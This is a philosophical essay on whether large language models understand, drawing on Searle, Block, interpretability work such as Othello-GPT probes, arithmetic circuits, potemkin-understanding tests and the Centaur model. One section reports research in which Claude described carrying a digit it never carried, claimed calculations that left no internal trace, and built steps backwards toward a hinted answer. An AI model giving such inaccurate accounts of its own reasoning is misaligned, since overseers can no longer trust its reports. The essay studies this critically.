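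Searle argues that a person could follow any program without understanding anything, so no program can be sufficient for understanding. He expressly distinguishes this from the point that the same behaviour can come from two different processes, which is Block's. Searle's argument is therefore an objection even to accounts that require the right internal procedure, including Dr Decode's, whereas Block's is an objection only to accounts based on behaviour. Someone who can multiply could square a number, multiply the result by 4.9 and report the answer without knowing that the numbers stand for seconds and metres. If Searle is right, running EQUATION gives a computer no more understanding of falling than running LOOK-UP does.

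Searle thinks that even a simulation of a Chinese speaker's brain wouldn't understand Chinese. He imagines a man who opens and closes valves in a network of water pipes, with a connection for every synapse, until Chinese answers come out. Neither the man nor the pipes, he argues, understand Chinese. Searle thinks that brains produce understanding through their causal powers, and that a program copies only the pattern of what a brain does. He allows that other materials might have those powers, and that Martians made of different stuff could understand things. Block, however, thinks some systems that only manipulate symbols are intelligent. He rules out others because the causal relations among their states don't mirror those among ours.

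The best-known response, the systems reply, is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the larger system does. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* explains the reply as a complaint that the example directs attention to the wrong agent. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If someone suggests that he now contains a subsystem that does understand it, Searle replies that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which.

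Even if the man memorises the whole program, his ignorance of Chinese doesn't settle whether the system he runs is ignorant too. When a laptop runs a program that imitates an old games console, everything in the imitation console is in the laptop, yet the console can crash while the laptop carries on normally. So something can be true of the laptop but false of the system it runs. But Searle is right that this doesn't show that the system understands anything. He objects that the only reason to think it does is that it gives good answers by following a program, and whether that is enough is the point in dispute.

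Searle also considers the reply that we know only from their behaviour that other people understand things, so we should judge machines the same way. The recent argument that LLMs have general intelligence uses a similar premise. Searle answers that he is asking what we attribute to other people when we say they understand, not how we know that they do.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Neither Block nor Searle describes in detail what happens inside a system that understands. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) try to do so in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*. They start from the common philosophical idea that to understand something is to grasp how things are connected. They then distinguish three tiers of understanding and tie each to a kind of structure that interpretability researchers can look for in a network. Interpretability research tries to find out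 what representations and procedures a trained network uses.

The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, which connects the different appearances of a single thing. At each stage of its work, a network holds a long list of numbers, its activations, which can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number. According to a widely held hypothesis, the network represents a concept, or "feature", as a direction in that space, and the point's distance along that direction shows how active the feature is. Researchers calculate this distance by multiplying each activation by the matching number in the feature's direction and adding the results. With only two numbers, activations of (3, 4) and a feature direction of (0.6, 0.8) give 1.8 + 3.2 = 5, so the feature is active. Activations of (4, −3) give 2.4 − 2.4 = 0, so it is inactive. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model, researchers at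 Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge that became active for mentions of the bridge in many languages and for pictures of it.

The level above understanding concepts is understanding facts, or "state-of-the-world understanding", which consists of connections between features. Beckmann and Queloz illustrate this with a network layer that, when a Golden Gate Bridge feature is active, adds 0.9 of a "San Francisco" direction, 1.0 of a "completed in 1937" direction and 0.8 of a "designed by Joseph Strauss" direction. Training fixes such connections, but a network may also track facts that change while it runs.

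Principled understanding is the highest level, where a system has a general procedure that connects many facts. To find one, researchers look for a circuit, a group of components that carries out a reusable computation. A simple circuit called an induction head completes repeated sequences. If a text contains "Michael Jordan" and later "Michael" again, an early component marks "Jordan" as the token that came after "Michael". At the second "Michael", a later component finds the token with that mark and makes "Jordan" more likely as the next word. This works just as well on random tokens, so the circuit hasn't just stored a link between two names. Beckmann and Queloz still don't count it as principled understanding because it doesn't connect any facts. Their main example of principled understanding is a small network that memorised sums in modular addition (the arithmetic of clocks) and later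 developed a general method for them.

By this standard, LOOK-UP has a list of facts, while EQUATION has the principle that connects them. But EQUATION has nothing like a concept of falling, because it has no feature that would respond both to a dropped stone and to a picture of one. Since the tiers are supposed to build on one another, it is doubtful that EQUATION would count as understanding falling at all. Requiring such features partly answers Searle's complaint that the symbols mean nothing to the system using them, though he would not accept this answer, because a feature is still part of a program.

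### When an inner state represents something

Any network that predicts text well will contain numbers that correlate with things in the world, and a correlation alone doesn't make a number a representation. Beckmann and Queloz therefore set further conditions, some of which they take from Yetman and from the philosopher Iwan Williams. For a state to represent the Golden Gate Bridge, on their account:

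- It must respond to the bridge in its many forms.
- It must respond most strongly only to the bridge, or it might stand for bridges or landmarks in general.
- It must help to cause what the system does in connection with the bridge.
- The system must use it in a way that explains its success at its task.
- It must be possible for the state to be wrong.

To test whether the Golden Gate feature had effects, the Anthropic researchers fixed it at ten times its normal maximum. When asked about its physical form, the model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. The last condition requires some standard by which this activation counts as a mistake. One theory holds that a state has the function of representing something if selection shaped it to do so. Training is a kind of selection, so on this theory a feature can misfire in the same sense that a heart can fail to pump.

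It is unclear how much that experiment shows, because a feature set to ten times its maximum may have effects it never has in normal use. A better test would make a small change to a state and compare the result with what the system should do if the state means what researchers think it means. This comparison requires a task with exact right answers.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A list of past moves shows which squares have discs, but not the discs' current colours, since a disc may have changed colour several times.

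Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to continue such lists with legal moves. It trained on 20 million games of random legal moves and had a vocabulary of 60 "words", one for each square that players can move to. Its input didn't include the rules or a board, or indicate which squares were next to each other. On new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy.

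To check whether the model had memorised the games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves, which removed a quarter of the game tree. This copy's error rate was still only 0.02%. It can't have been recalling the C5 games, since none were in its training data, but it might have learned rules of thumb from the other openings that happened to work for C5 too.

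They then used probes to examine the network's activations. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict something from a network's activations, in this case whether each square is black, white or empty. A probe with its own hidden layer was wrong about only 1.7% of squares at the network's best layer. When Li and colleagues applied the same kind of probe to an untrained network, it was wrong about at least 25%. A linear probe, which can only use weighted sums of the activations, was always wrong about at least 20% of squares, even on the trained network.

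*Agentic Large Language Models* raises the possibility that a probe with its own hidden layer computes the board itself instead of reading it from the network. The comparison with an untrained network makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out, since training may put the list of moves into a form that a probe can use more easily. Beckmann and Queloz discuss a related objection. A classifier could find jet streams in the numbers of a climate model that has no variable for them, but nobody would conclude that the climate model understands jet streams.

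Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found a much simpler description by training linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). These probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for probes that predicted black or white. The reason is probably that the players alternate, so telling whether a disc is black requires knowing both whether it is "mine" and whose turn it is. Combining two such facts is a standard example of what a linear classifier can't do.

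High accuracy could still be misleading if most of the board is easy to predict without tracking colour changes. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares the probe with a baseline that predicts the board as if no disc ever changed colour. The "mine" and "yours" probe closes 92% of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. For instance, if the baseline predicted 88% of squares correctly, a probe that predicted 99% correctly would close 11 of the remaining 12 percentage points.

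This shows only that the activations contain the information. To test whether the model uses it, Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through the model's computation until the probe's output changed for the colour of one disc. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even for boards that no legal game could produce. Nanda and colleagues got the same effect just by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the activations. They counted the model's errors relative to the altered board, including legal moves it missed. Changing a disc's colour this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10, and erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02.

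These edits are the best evidence that the model represents the board. They also meet the condition about error. After an edit, the model predicts moves that are illegal on the real board, and the natural explanation is that its representation of the board is now wrong. The result does not seem to be limited to one network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*).

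*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account of the model, in which it first updates its internal board and then uses that board to find legal moves. Nanda and colleagues compared the earliest layer at which all 64 squares were right with the earliest layer at which the predicted moves were right, and found that this order sometimes reversed from about move 30, halfway through the game. The reversals became more common as the board filled up. Near the end, most empty squares are likelier to be legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough, such as checking whether an empty square has the opponent's discs around it.

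Beckmann and Queloz conclude that a model may switch between tracking the world and using a heuristic, depending on which takes less computation. But Nanda and colleagues also edited the board in 1,000 late positions, and the model still followed the edits, with only 0.112 errors on average. It therefore seems to use the board throughout the game and to add simpler rules late on. Beckmann and Queloz report that other researchers have since found simple rules inside the model. For instance, some neurons track how far the game has gone and raise the probability of moves that are more common later, such as those at the edge of the board.

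Whatever Othello-GPT understands is narrow. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) defines the thing to be understood as how moves change the board and which moves are legal. It doesn't include strategy, which wouldn't have helped the model predict the random moves it was trained on. The board, with 64 squares that each have three possible states, is also far simpler than most of what people want AI systems to understand.

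### Objections to looking inside

A system can contain the right structure without using it. If a programmer typed d = ½gt² into LOOK-UP's code as a comment, which the computer skips, the program would contain the law of falling bodies and still get every answer from its table. Chen and colleagues imagine research showing that someone's brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation, even though the person commonly misapplies it. We might hesitate to say that this person understands the law.

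The requirement that a state have effects deals with LOOK-UP's comment. Chen and colleagues ask whether such a requirement brings abilities back into an account meant to be about internal processes. It does to some extent, since a state that never affected behaviour wouldn't count. But good behaviour still wouldn't be sufficient, and Blockhead would still not qualify as understanding.

Some people worry that a mechanistic account will favour whatever resembles us. Block imagines that we meet Martians who trade with us, contribute to our journals and make films we enjoy. Psychologists on both planets then discover that Martian minds work by very different mechanisms. Block says it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians aren't intelligent. His own view avoids this because it rules out only one kind of processing.

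A positive list of structures runs a greater risk. Beckmann and Queloz base their argument partly on Othello-GPT storing its board in a form that people find intelligible and that matches a human player's point of view. That form makes the board easier to find, but it doesn't seem relevant to whether the model understands. A network that stored the board in a form nobody could decipher, but used it equally well, would seem to understand Othello just as much. Their conditions about causes and use don't have this problem, because a mind very unlike ours could meet them.

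The hardest objection is that nobody agrees on how much detail matters. One version of EQUATION might multiply ½ by g before squaring the time, and another might square the time first. Whether these are one process or two depends on how finely we describe them. Hardly any two programs work the same way if described in enough detail, but with little enough detail even EQUATION and LOOK-UP do, since both "turn a time into a distance". Chen and colleagues consider choosing which internal properties matter a major challenge for accounts of this kind.

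A mechanistic theorist can reduce the problem by asking a narrower question. Deciding whether EQUATION has a general rule for distance doesn't require deciding whether its two versions are the same process, since both have the rule and LOOK-UP doesn't. Similarly, Block thinks neither of his two machines is more intelligent than the other, even though they search their tapes differently. This approach works when the account specifies which structure to look for. It doesn't help with human-like understanding, because that requires judging whether a system's process is the same kind as ours.

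### Mixed accounts and further requirements

Some accounts define understanding by both internal structure and abilities. Chen and colleagues cite Daniel Wilkenfeld's "Understanding as compression" as an example. On this view, roughly, someone understands a thing better if they can get more useful information about it from a more compact representation. EQUATION is both compact and useful, since a few symbols give it a distance for any time, while LOOK-UP needs another entry for every new time. Understanding requires both qualities. The formula d = 0 is even shorter than EQUATION's but useless, and Blockhead gives excellent answers but needs a table too large to fit in the universe. Dennett's amended definition is also a mixed account, because it limits searching.

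A mixed account still needs a way to weigh one part against the other. LOOK-UP was more accurate than EQUATION on the original assessment because its measurements included air resistance. How much accuracy a shorter representation is worth probably depends on what someone wants to know about falling objects. If so, two people with different purposes could rank the programs differently without either being wrong.

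Other philosophers add a requirement about history. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex from many conversations. Another Alex, whom it has never met, is so similar that conversations with her would have left the system in the same state. If we think the system understands only the first Alex, the difference must lie in how it acquired its internal state and abilities, because these are the same whichever Alex we ask about. This requirement matters for LLMs, which have never seen a strawberry but have learned from text by people who have. Some philosophers think this indirect link is enough for a model's word "strawberry" to refer to strawberries, while others require contact through senses and movement, or an intention to communicate.

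A final requirement is experience. A mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she doesn't know what love is means that her daughter hasn't felt it, even if she can use the word correctly. People who discuss AI mostly bring up this requirement either to reject it or to deny that machines understand anything. Chen and colleagues suggest that experience may sometimes be a cause of understanding without being part of it. Perhaps people can't form an accurate idea of love without having felt it, but their understanding would still consist of the idea. If so, a machine that got the same idea in some other way would understand love too, unless understanding also depends on how the idea was acquired.

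## Whether the same behaviour implies the same process

Suppose Ann and Ben each have to put the cards 7, 4, 9 and 2 in order, lowest first. Ann repeatedly finds the lowest card left and adds it to the end of her row, which grows from 2 to 2 4, then 2 4 7, then 2 4 7 9. Ben takes the cards in the order given and puts each one in its place among those he has already laid down, so his row goes from 7 to 4 7, then 4 7 9, then 2 4 7 9. Computer scientists call Ann's method selection sort and Ben's insertion sort. Both methods work for any set of cards, so they compute the same function, but here the two rows differ at every step until the last.

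Someone who saw only the finished rows couldn't tell Ann from Ben, but timing them would help. If 1,000 cards are already in order, Ben makes only 999 comparisons, because he compares each new card with the last one in his row and can place it right after. Ann makes 499,500 comparisons (999 + 998 + … + 1) whatever order the cards start in. Ben needs that many only if the cards start in reverse. So a person who finishes much faster when the cards are nearly in order probably isn't using Ann's method.

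### Marr's levels and Pylyshyn's two kinds of equivalence

David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision, distinguished three levels at which one can explain an information-processing system. His book *Vision* (1982) uses a shop till as an example. The computational level covers what function the till computes and why that function suits the job. The till adds prices, and addition is suitable because the total shouldn't depend on the order in which the cashier enters the goods. The algorithmic level covers the representations and steps, such as whether the till uses decimal or binary numbers and how it carries. The implementation level covers the physical parts, such as cogs or transistors. Questions about process concern the algorithmic level, which is where Ann and Ben differ.

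The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn distinguished two ways a program can be equivalent to a person. It is weakly equivalent if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if it also uses the same procedure, with the same representations and basic steps. Pylyshyn thought a theory of the mind needed strong equivalence, because a program that only gives the same answers as people doesn't explain how people arrive at them.

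He looked for three kinds of evidence beyond the answers themselves:

- **Relative times.** Absolute speed depends on the hardware, but the pattern of fast and slow answers depends partly on the procedure. People usually take longer over 36 + 59, which needs a carry, than over 36 + 53, which doesn't. A program that adds as they do should need extra steps for the same sums.
- **Errors.** Different procedures tend to go wrong in different places.
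- **What changes the behaviour.** If someone tells Ben that his cards are already in order, he may not bother to sort them. But telling people that the two lines in an optical illusion are equally long doesn't make the lines look equal. Pylyshyn took this to show that some behaviour comes from reasoning about what one believes and some from fixed machinery, and a strongly equivalent program should have the same division.

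Strong equivalence, like every mechanistic account, must specify how much detail counts towards "the same procedure". Pylyshyn answered that the basic steps are whatever operations the mind's architecture provides, but there is no agreed list of those operations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* recalls his warning about both extremes. A model with no restrictions on how it works need only match inputs and outputs, while a model with every possible restriction is a whole human being. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener made a similar point in 1945, writing that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one.

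The LAPITHS paper therefore treats likeness of process as a matter of degree. Its claim that an aeroplane flies by entirely different mechanisms from a bird seems too strong even by that standard. Both stay up because their wings push air downwards, although only the bird flaps them. Whether they fly "the same way" depends on whether the question is about lift or propulsion.

### The argument from other minds

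People hardly ever time each other's sums, yet they take for granted that others think roughly as they do. Philosophers call the usual justification the argument from analogy to other minds, and John Stuart Mill gave a famous version. Mill wanted to show that other people have feelings at all. Applied to the process behind a sum, the argument goes like this:

1. When I add 36 and 59, I get 95 by adding the units, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.
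2. My neighbour also gets 95, and gets other sums right too.
3. My neighbour's brain has the same general plan as mine, works under similar limits and had a similar upbringing.
4. So my neighbour probably adds the way I do.

The argument depends mostly on the third premise. There are 10,000 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and hardly anyone could memorise all the answers, so the neighbour is unlikely to be using a look-up table. Schools teach carrying, so the neighbour probably carries. Without these facts about memory and schooling, the neighbour's right answers would fit any correct procedure.

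Many adults would work out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. Even a neighbour has only enough in common with us to make it likely that they use one of a few familiar methods, and the argument doesn't establish which one.

For an LLM, the second premise often holds and the third mostly fails. An artificial neural network resembles a brain only loosely. Its limits are also different, since a model with billions of adjustable numbers can easily store a table of 10,000 sums. Upbringing is the closest match, because a model's training text includes many explanations of carrying written by people. But training adjusts the model according to how well it predicts text, not whether it adds 36 and 59 by the method the text explains.

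It is still hard not to infer the same process from the same behaviour. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?*, Keyon Vafa, who tests what AI models understand, says that when we see something speak and write proofs as people do, we naturally think it must have a mental model of the world like ours. The philosopher Cheryl Chen adds that when a person says "It's raining", we assume they know about weather and have felt rain on their skin.

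Another argument from behaviour to process applies even to systems without similar brains. If only a few procedures can do a task well, anything that does it well probably uses one of them. Octopuses and vertebrates separately evolved eyes with a lens and a retina, probably because there are few other good ways to form a sharp image. The strength of this argument depends on the task. It is weak for adding two-digit numbers, because there are many ways to do it and most take little computation.

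### How one language model adds 36 and 59

*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), by the AI company Anthropic, explains that its 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses several paths in parallel to add 36 and 59 without writing out any working. One path estimates the size of the answer, using features that respond to adding something near 36 to something near 60, and arrives at about 92. Another works out the last digit, using a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Together they give 95, the number ending in 5 that is nearest to 92.

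This method doesn't involve carrying, but it would give the same answer as the school method for every pair of two-digit numbers, as long as the estimate was always less than 5 away from the true sum. An estimator that good and a careful pupil would be weakly but not strongly equivalent. They would share one step, since many people have also memorised that 6 and 9 make 15.

The model uses the same feature for 6 + 9 even when the text doesn't contain a written sum. For example, the journal *Polymer* began in 1960, so its volume 36 came out in 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the model completes a reference to that volume, the feature helps it predict the year. The researchers swapped the feature for one that responds to 9 + 9, and the predicted year changed to 1998. So the model can reuse a piece of arithmetic in different contexts, which is more than storing the answer to one question.

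When the researchers asked the model how it had got 95, its answer described the school method, including the carried 1. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating human-written explanations, but had to learn to calculate them internally without any such guide. If so, the explanation is poor evidence about the process. People's explanations can be poor evidence too. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They tended to choose the pair furthest to the right, but none gave its position as a reason.

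This problem can remain even when a model writes out its working before it answers. A model that carries the 1 on the page uses the school method in the same sense as a pupil with a pencil, but the written steps may not be what produces the answer. Ananya reports in *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests* that Nouha Dziri and colleagues checked each step of multiplications by GPT-4 and earlier models. They found that some final answers were right even though the steps before them were completely wrong.

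Anthropic found that Claude's written working sometimes matched its internal computation and sometimes did not. When Claude had to work out the square root of 0.64, its activations included the intermediate step of taking the square root of 64, as its written working implied. When it had to find the cosine of a large number, it sometimes wrote that it had done a calculation, but the researchers could find no trace of it. When they gave it a hint about the answer, it sometimes worked backwards and produced steps that led to the hinted answer.

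Anthropic warns that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even for short questions, and that some of what it shows may be an artefact of the tools. The model may therefore have other paths for addition that nobody has seen.

### Many mechanisms at once

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found an even less tidy process in four older open models, including two sizes of Llama 3. They concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or memorised answers. The bag is a large collection of simple rules that each make some answers a little more likely.

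One of their examples is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron (a single unit of the network) becomes active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it makes numbers in that range more likely. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. Together, such rules can produce an exact answer. For example, if one rule makes numbers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for numbers from 140 to 165, and a third for numbers ending in 8, then 158 is the only number that fits all three.

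To find the important neurons, the researchers ran a model on one sum, replaced some of its activations with those from a different sum, and measured how much the answer changed. They found that about 200 neurons per layer in the later half of the network, or 1.5% of the total, were enough for correct arithmetic. They could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable rule. They then used ablation, which means disabling part of a network to see how its behaviour changes. Disabling all the neurons for one rule reduced accuracy on sums to which the rule applied by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and reduced it less on other sums. The remaining rules probably explain why accuracy didn't fall to zero.

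The sums the models got wrong had slightly more relevant neurons than the ones they got right, so the errors do not seem to come from having too few rules that cover those sums. But the relevant neurons contributed less in total to the right answer when the models failed, and some did not respond when their rule applied.

The word "heuristic" is somewhat misleading for these rules. The network that told stars from moons by their position relied on something unrelated to being a star, whereas 226 − 68 does lie between 150 and 180. Each rule is a partial but correct description of the answer, and a set of such rules that never misfired would be an algorithm, though an unusual one. The difference between these models and a calculator is how often their rules misfire. Nikankin and colleagues also note that the models they studied read a number like 226 as a single token, while the school method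 requires separate digits. A model that reads one digit at a time might work differently.

Beckmann and Queloz think that this mixture is typical of LLMs. Nothing in training limits a model to one mechanism per task, so it develops many, and they all run at once. When a model completes a sentence about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one mechanism responds to words like "plays" and "sport" and makes every sport more likely, while another responds to the name and makes basketball more likely. The mechanisms also vary in quality, from word-for-word memorisation to general procedures. In one study Beckmann and Queloz discuss, researchers removed the parts of a model that mattered for only a few inputs. The model became much worse at reciting text and answering factual questions from memory, but could still mostly reason logically.

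A faulty mechanism can therefore override a sound one in the same model. Beckmann and Queloz describe a model with a circuit that correctly follows the logical form of an argument. The model was still less likely to accept a valid argument that apples are institutions than a valid argument that apples are fruits, because other mechanisms responded to how plausible the statements were.

The obvious reply is that people also use shortcuts and run competing processes in parallel. The apples example supports this reply, because people make the same mistake. In a 1983 experiment by Jonathan Evans and colleagues, people accepted valid arguments 89% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 56% of the time when it wasn't. Beckmann and Queloz answer that people can notice a shortcut, override it and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They argue that LLMs have no central control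 of this kind, beyond some scattered checks.

This answer compares what people can do at their best with what LLMs do in ordinary use. Someone who answers 36 + 59 at a glance isn't looking for principles either. A fair comparison would measure how often people and LLMs override a shortcut when there is a reason to, and we can't learn that from a list of mechanisms or a list of human abilities. Beckmann and Queloz are more convincing when they say that we can't tell from good answers which mechanisms produced them. That is true of people as well, but for people we have the background knowledge that the argument from other minds relies on.

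### Comparing errors instead of scores

Errors are often more informative than right answers, which look the same whichever procedure produces them. But a single error doesn't identify the method if another method can produce it too. For example, a pupil who uses the school method but forgets to carry answers 85 to 36 + 59. The estimating method also gives 85 if the estimate is 88 instead of 92, because 85 is then the nearest number that ends in 5.

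A pattern of errors is more informative. A forgotten carry always makes the answer too small, and it can happen only in a sum that needs a carry. A bad estimate can make the answer too large or too small, and it can cause errors even in sums that need no carry, such as 32 + 54, where an estimate of 92 would turn 86 into 96. After seeing a few dozen mistakes, an observer could probably tell which method had produced them.

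Robert Geirhos and colleagues proposed a way to measure shared errors in *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares people with networks that classify images. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement that one would expect by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each gets 900 out of 1,000 images right. If their errors are independent, both will be right on about 81% of the images and both wrong on about 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. If they have 55 errors in common instead of the expected 10, they agree on 91% of the images. That is 9 percentage points above the expected agreement, out of a possible 18, so κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. A κ of 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and 1 means they fail on exactly the same images.

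The networks in that study agreed with one another far more than they agreed with people. Their consistency with people was only a little above chance, even when they were about as accurate. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021), Geirhos and other colleagues tested newer networks, the best of which were more accurate than people on most of the distorted images. These networks still made different errors from people, but in many cases their consistency with people improved when developers used 10 to 1,000 times as much training data. So the difference in errors can shrink without anyone designing a network to see as people do.

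Low consistency is good evidence that two systems don't compute the same function, provided that their errors aren't just random slips. High consistency is harder to interpret. Two observers may fail on the same images because the images are too blurry for almost any procedure to classify. An LLM may repeat a common human mistake because the mistake is common in its training text. And since κ counts only whether answers are wrong, it treats two observers as agreeing even if one mistakes a cat for a dog and the other mistakes it for a teapot. Shared errors are strong evidence of a shared process only when other plausible processes would have made different errors. Even then, the errors are only outputs, and Block's programmers could have reproduced Aunt Bertha's mistakes without reproducing her thinking by writing them into their table.

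### Exams that assume human mistakes

Errors also matter because people who write exams rely on knowing which mistakes people make. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, base an argument about testing LLMs on this observation. An interpretation of a concept, such as a haiku, labels each piece of text that might be an example of it as valid or invalid, and one interpretation is correct. People who misunderstand the concept have other interpretations, but only a limited number of these occur in practice. An exam therefore needs just enough questions that nobody with one of those wrong interpretations can answer them all correctly. Mancoridis and colleagues call such a set of questions a keystone.

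Suppose a haiku is any poem with lines of five, seven and five syllables, and that people misunderstand this in only two ways. Some think the pattern is 5-8-5, and others think any three lines with 17 syllables in total will do. Asking whether a 5-7-5 poem is a haiku and whether a 7-5-5 poem is one is then enough to test whether someone understands haikus. Someone who expects 5-8-5 will get the first question wrong, and someone who only counts to 17 will get the second wrong.

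Now suppose a machine calls a poem a haiku if it mentions cherry blossom. If the 5-7-5 poem mentions blossom and the other doesn't, the machine passes. It agrees with f\* on every keystone question, but its interpretation is wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test for LLMs if LLMs misunderstand things in the same ways as people. Strictly, a weaker condition is enough, namely that no misunderstanding an LLM might have would let it pass. But exam writers have no experience of how LLMs misunderstand things.

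To look for potemkins, Mancoridis and colleagues tested seven models from 2024 and early 2025 on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The researchers treated a correct definition as the keystone and then asked the models to use the concept:

| Task after a correct definition | Potemkin rate | Share of answers that were wrong |
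| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Produce an example | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something to make it an example, or stop it being one | 0.40 | 40% |

The researchers doubled the first rate so that guessing would score 1, which makes it look worse than it is. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, failed to complete a poem in that scheme, and then correctly judged that its own words didn't rhyme.

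They also asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, asked it to classify what it had written. GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time, which gave it an inconsistency score of 0.64 on a scale where 1 is no better than guessing. OpenAI's o3-mini, which had extra training in reasoning, scored only 0.03. A consistent model can still be wrong, but o3-mini's score suggests that this kind of incoherence isn't a permanent feature of LLMs.

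The study's weak point is its claim about people. Mancoridis and colleagues hold that no human would combine right and wrong answers in these ways, but they support this with examples and didn't give the same tasks to a human group. Many students can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. The researchers accept that a definition alone may be too easy a keystone, so they simulated harder ones that also required several correct classifications. These improved the models' later performance only modestly, which makes the result more convincing but still doesn't show how often people would fail. The argument about exams doesn't depend on that rate, because it requires only that models could misunderstand things in ways exam writers didn't expect.

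In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell reports that her group gave people and AI models visual puzzles and asked them to state the rule behind each answer. When their answers were right, people stated the intended rule about 90% of the time and models about 70%. This suggests that a right answer is better evidence of the intended reasoning in a person than in a model, but a stated rule may not be the rule that produced the answer, as Claude's account of carrying the 1 shows.

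### Centaur, a model fitted to human choices

If shared errors were enough to show a shared process, one could try to model the human mind by training a network to make the same choices as people, good and bad. Marcel Binz and colleagues did something close to this with Centaur in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025). They made Centaur by further training Llama 3.1, an LLM with 70 billion parameters, on a dataset called Psych-101, which contains 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people in 160 psychology experiments, according to *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). They described each experiment in words and trained the model to predict what each participant would do next.

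*Centaur: A model without a theory*, a critique, acknowledges that Centaur predicted people's behaviour better than existing cognitive models in 159 of the 160 experiments. Binz and colleagues also found that training on human choices made the model's activations more similar to human brain activity. They see Centaur as a step towards a single theory of the human mind.

Critics mostly accept that Centaur predicts well but deny that this reveals how people think. The LAPITHS paper calls the mistake an "ascription fallacy", which means explaining a machine's output by the theory that explains similar output in people. It adds that the match is unsurprising because Centaur was trained to produce it. Two strangers who give the same unusual wrong answer in an exam may have reasoned alike, but their agreement is much weaker evidence of this if one of them practised on the other's past answers.

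LAPITHS also tries to get results similar to Centaur's without training on human choices. It uses the two-step task, which psychologists designed to separate two ways of choosing. In a typical version, the player picks one of two spaceships and looks for treasure where it lands. Each ship usually flies to its own planet but occasionally flies to the other one. A player who finds treasure after one of these rare flights might choose the same ship again. A player who plans ahead will switch, because the other ship is more likely to go to that planet. Other LLMs, given only a description of how the task works, matched human choices about as well as Centaur did, and in some cases the difference wasn't statistically significant. Models without Centaur's training also showed high similarity to brain activity. LAPITHS argues that such similarity can arise because people and models are dealing with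 the same task, whatever steps they take.

Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, object that Centaur could have fitted almost anything. A serious theory of memory rules some things out, such as memories that become easier to recall the longer they go unused. If people's memories did work that way, the theory would be refuted, but Centaur's method would learn the new pattern. They conclude that Centaur is leading towards a unified model of behaviour without cognition. They seem right about Centaur as an explanation, though a good predictor is still useful to theorists. If Centaur predicts choices that a theory can't, the theory is missing some regularity in what people do.

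Centaur also matches people poorly on the kinds of evidence Pylyshyn wanted. Orr and colleagues point out that all its responses take the same time, apart from differences in hardware, whereas people are slower at some tasks than others. In a news report quoted in ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers describes tests in which Centaur recalled up to 256 digits, when people usually manage about seven, and gave reaction times of one millisecond when prompted to. Bowers compares it to a digital clock that shows the same time as an analogue one but works quite differently inside.

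The same problem affects research on reading, where people slow down at words they didn't expect. Psychologists use LLMs to estimate how predictable each word is, then check whether less predictable words take longer to read. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, argue that mainstream LLMs are becoming less useful for this research. A model that has read far more than any person can predict an obscure name that would surprise most readers, so its estimates may imply no delay where people pause. Getting better at predicting words can therefore make a model less useful for studying how people predict them.

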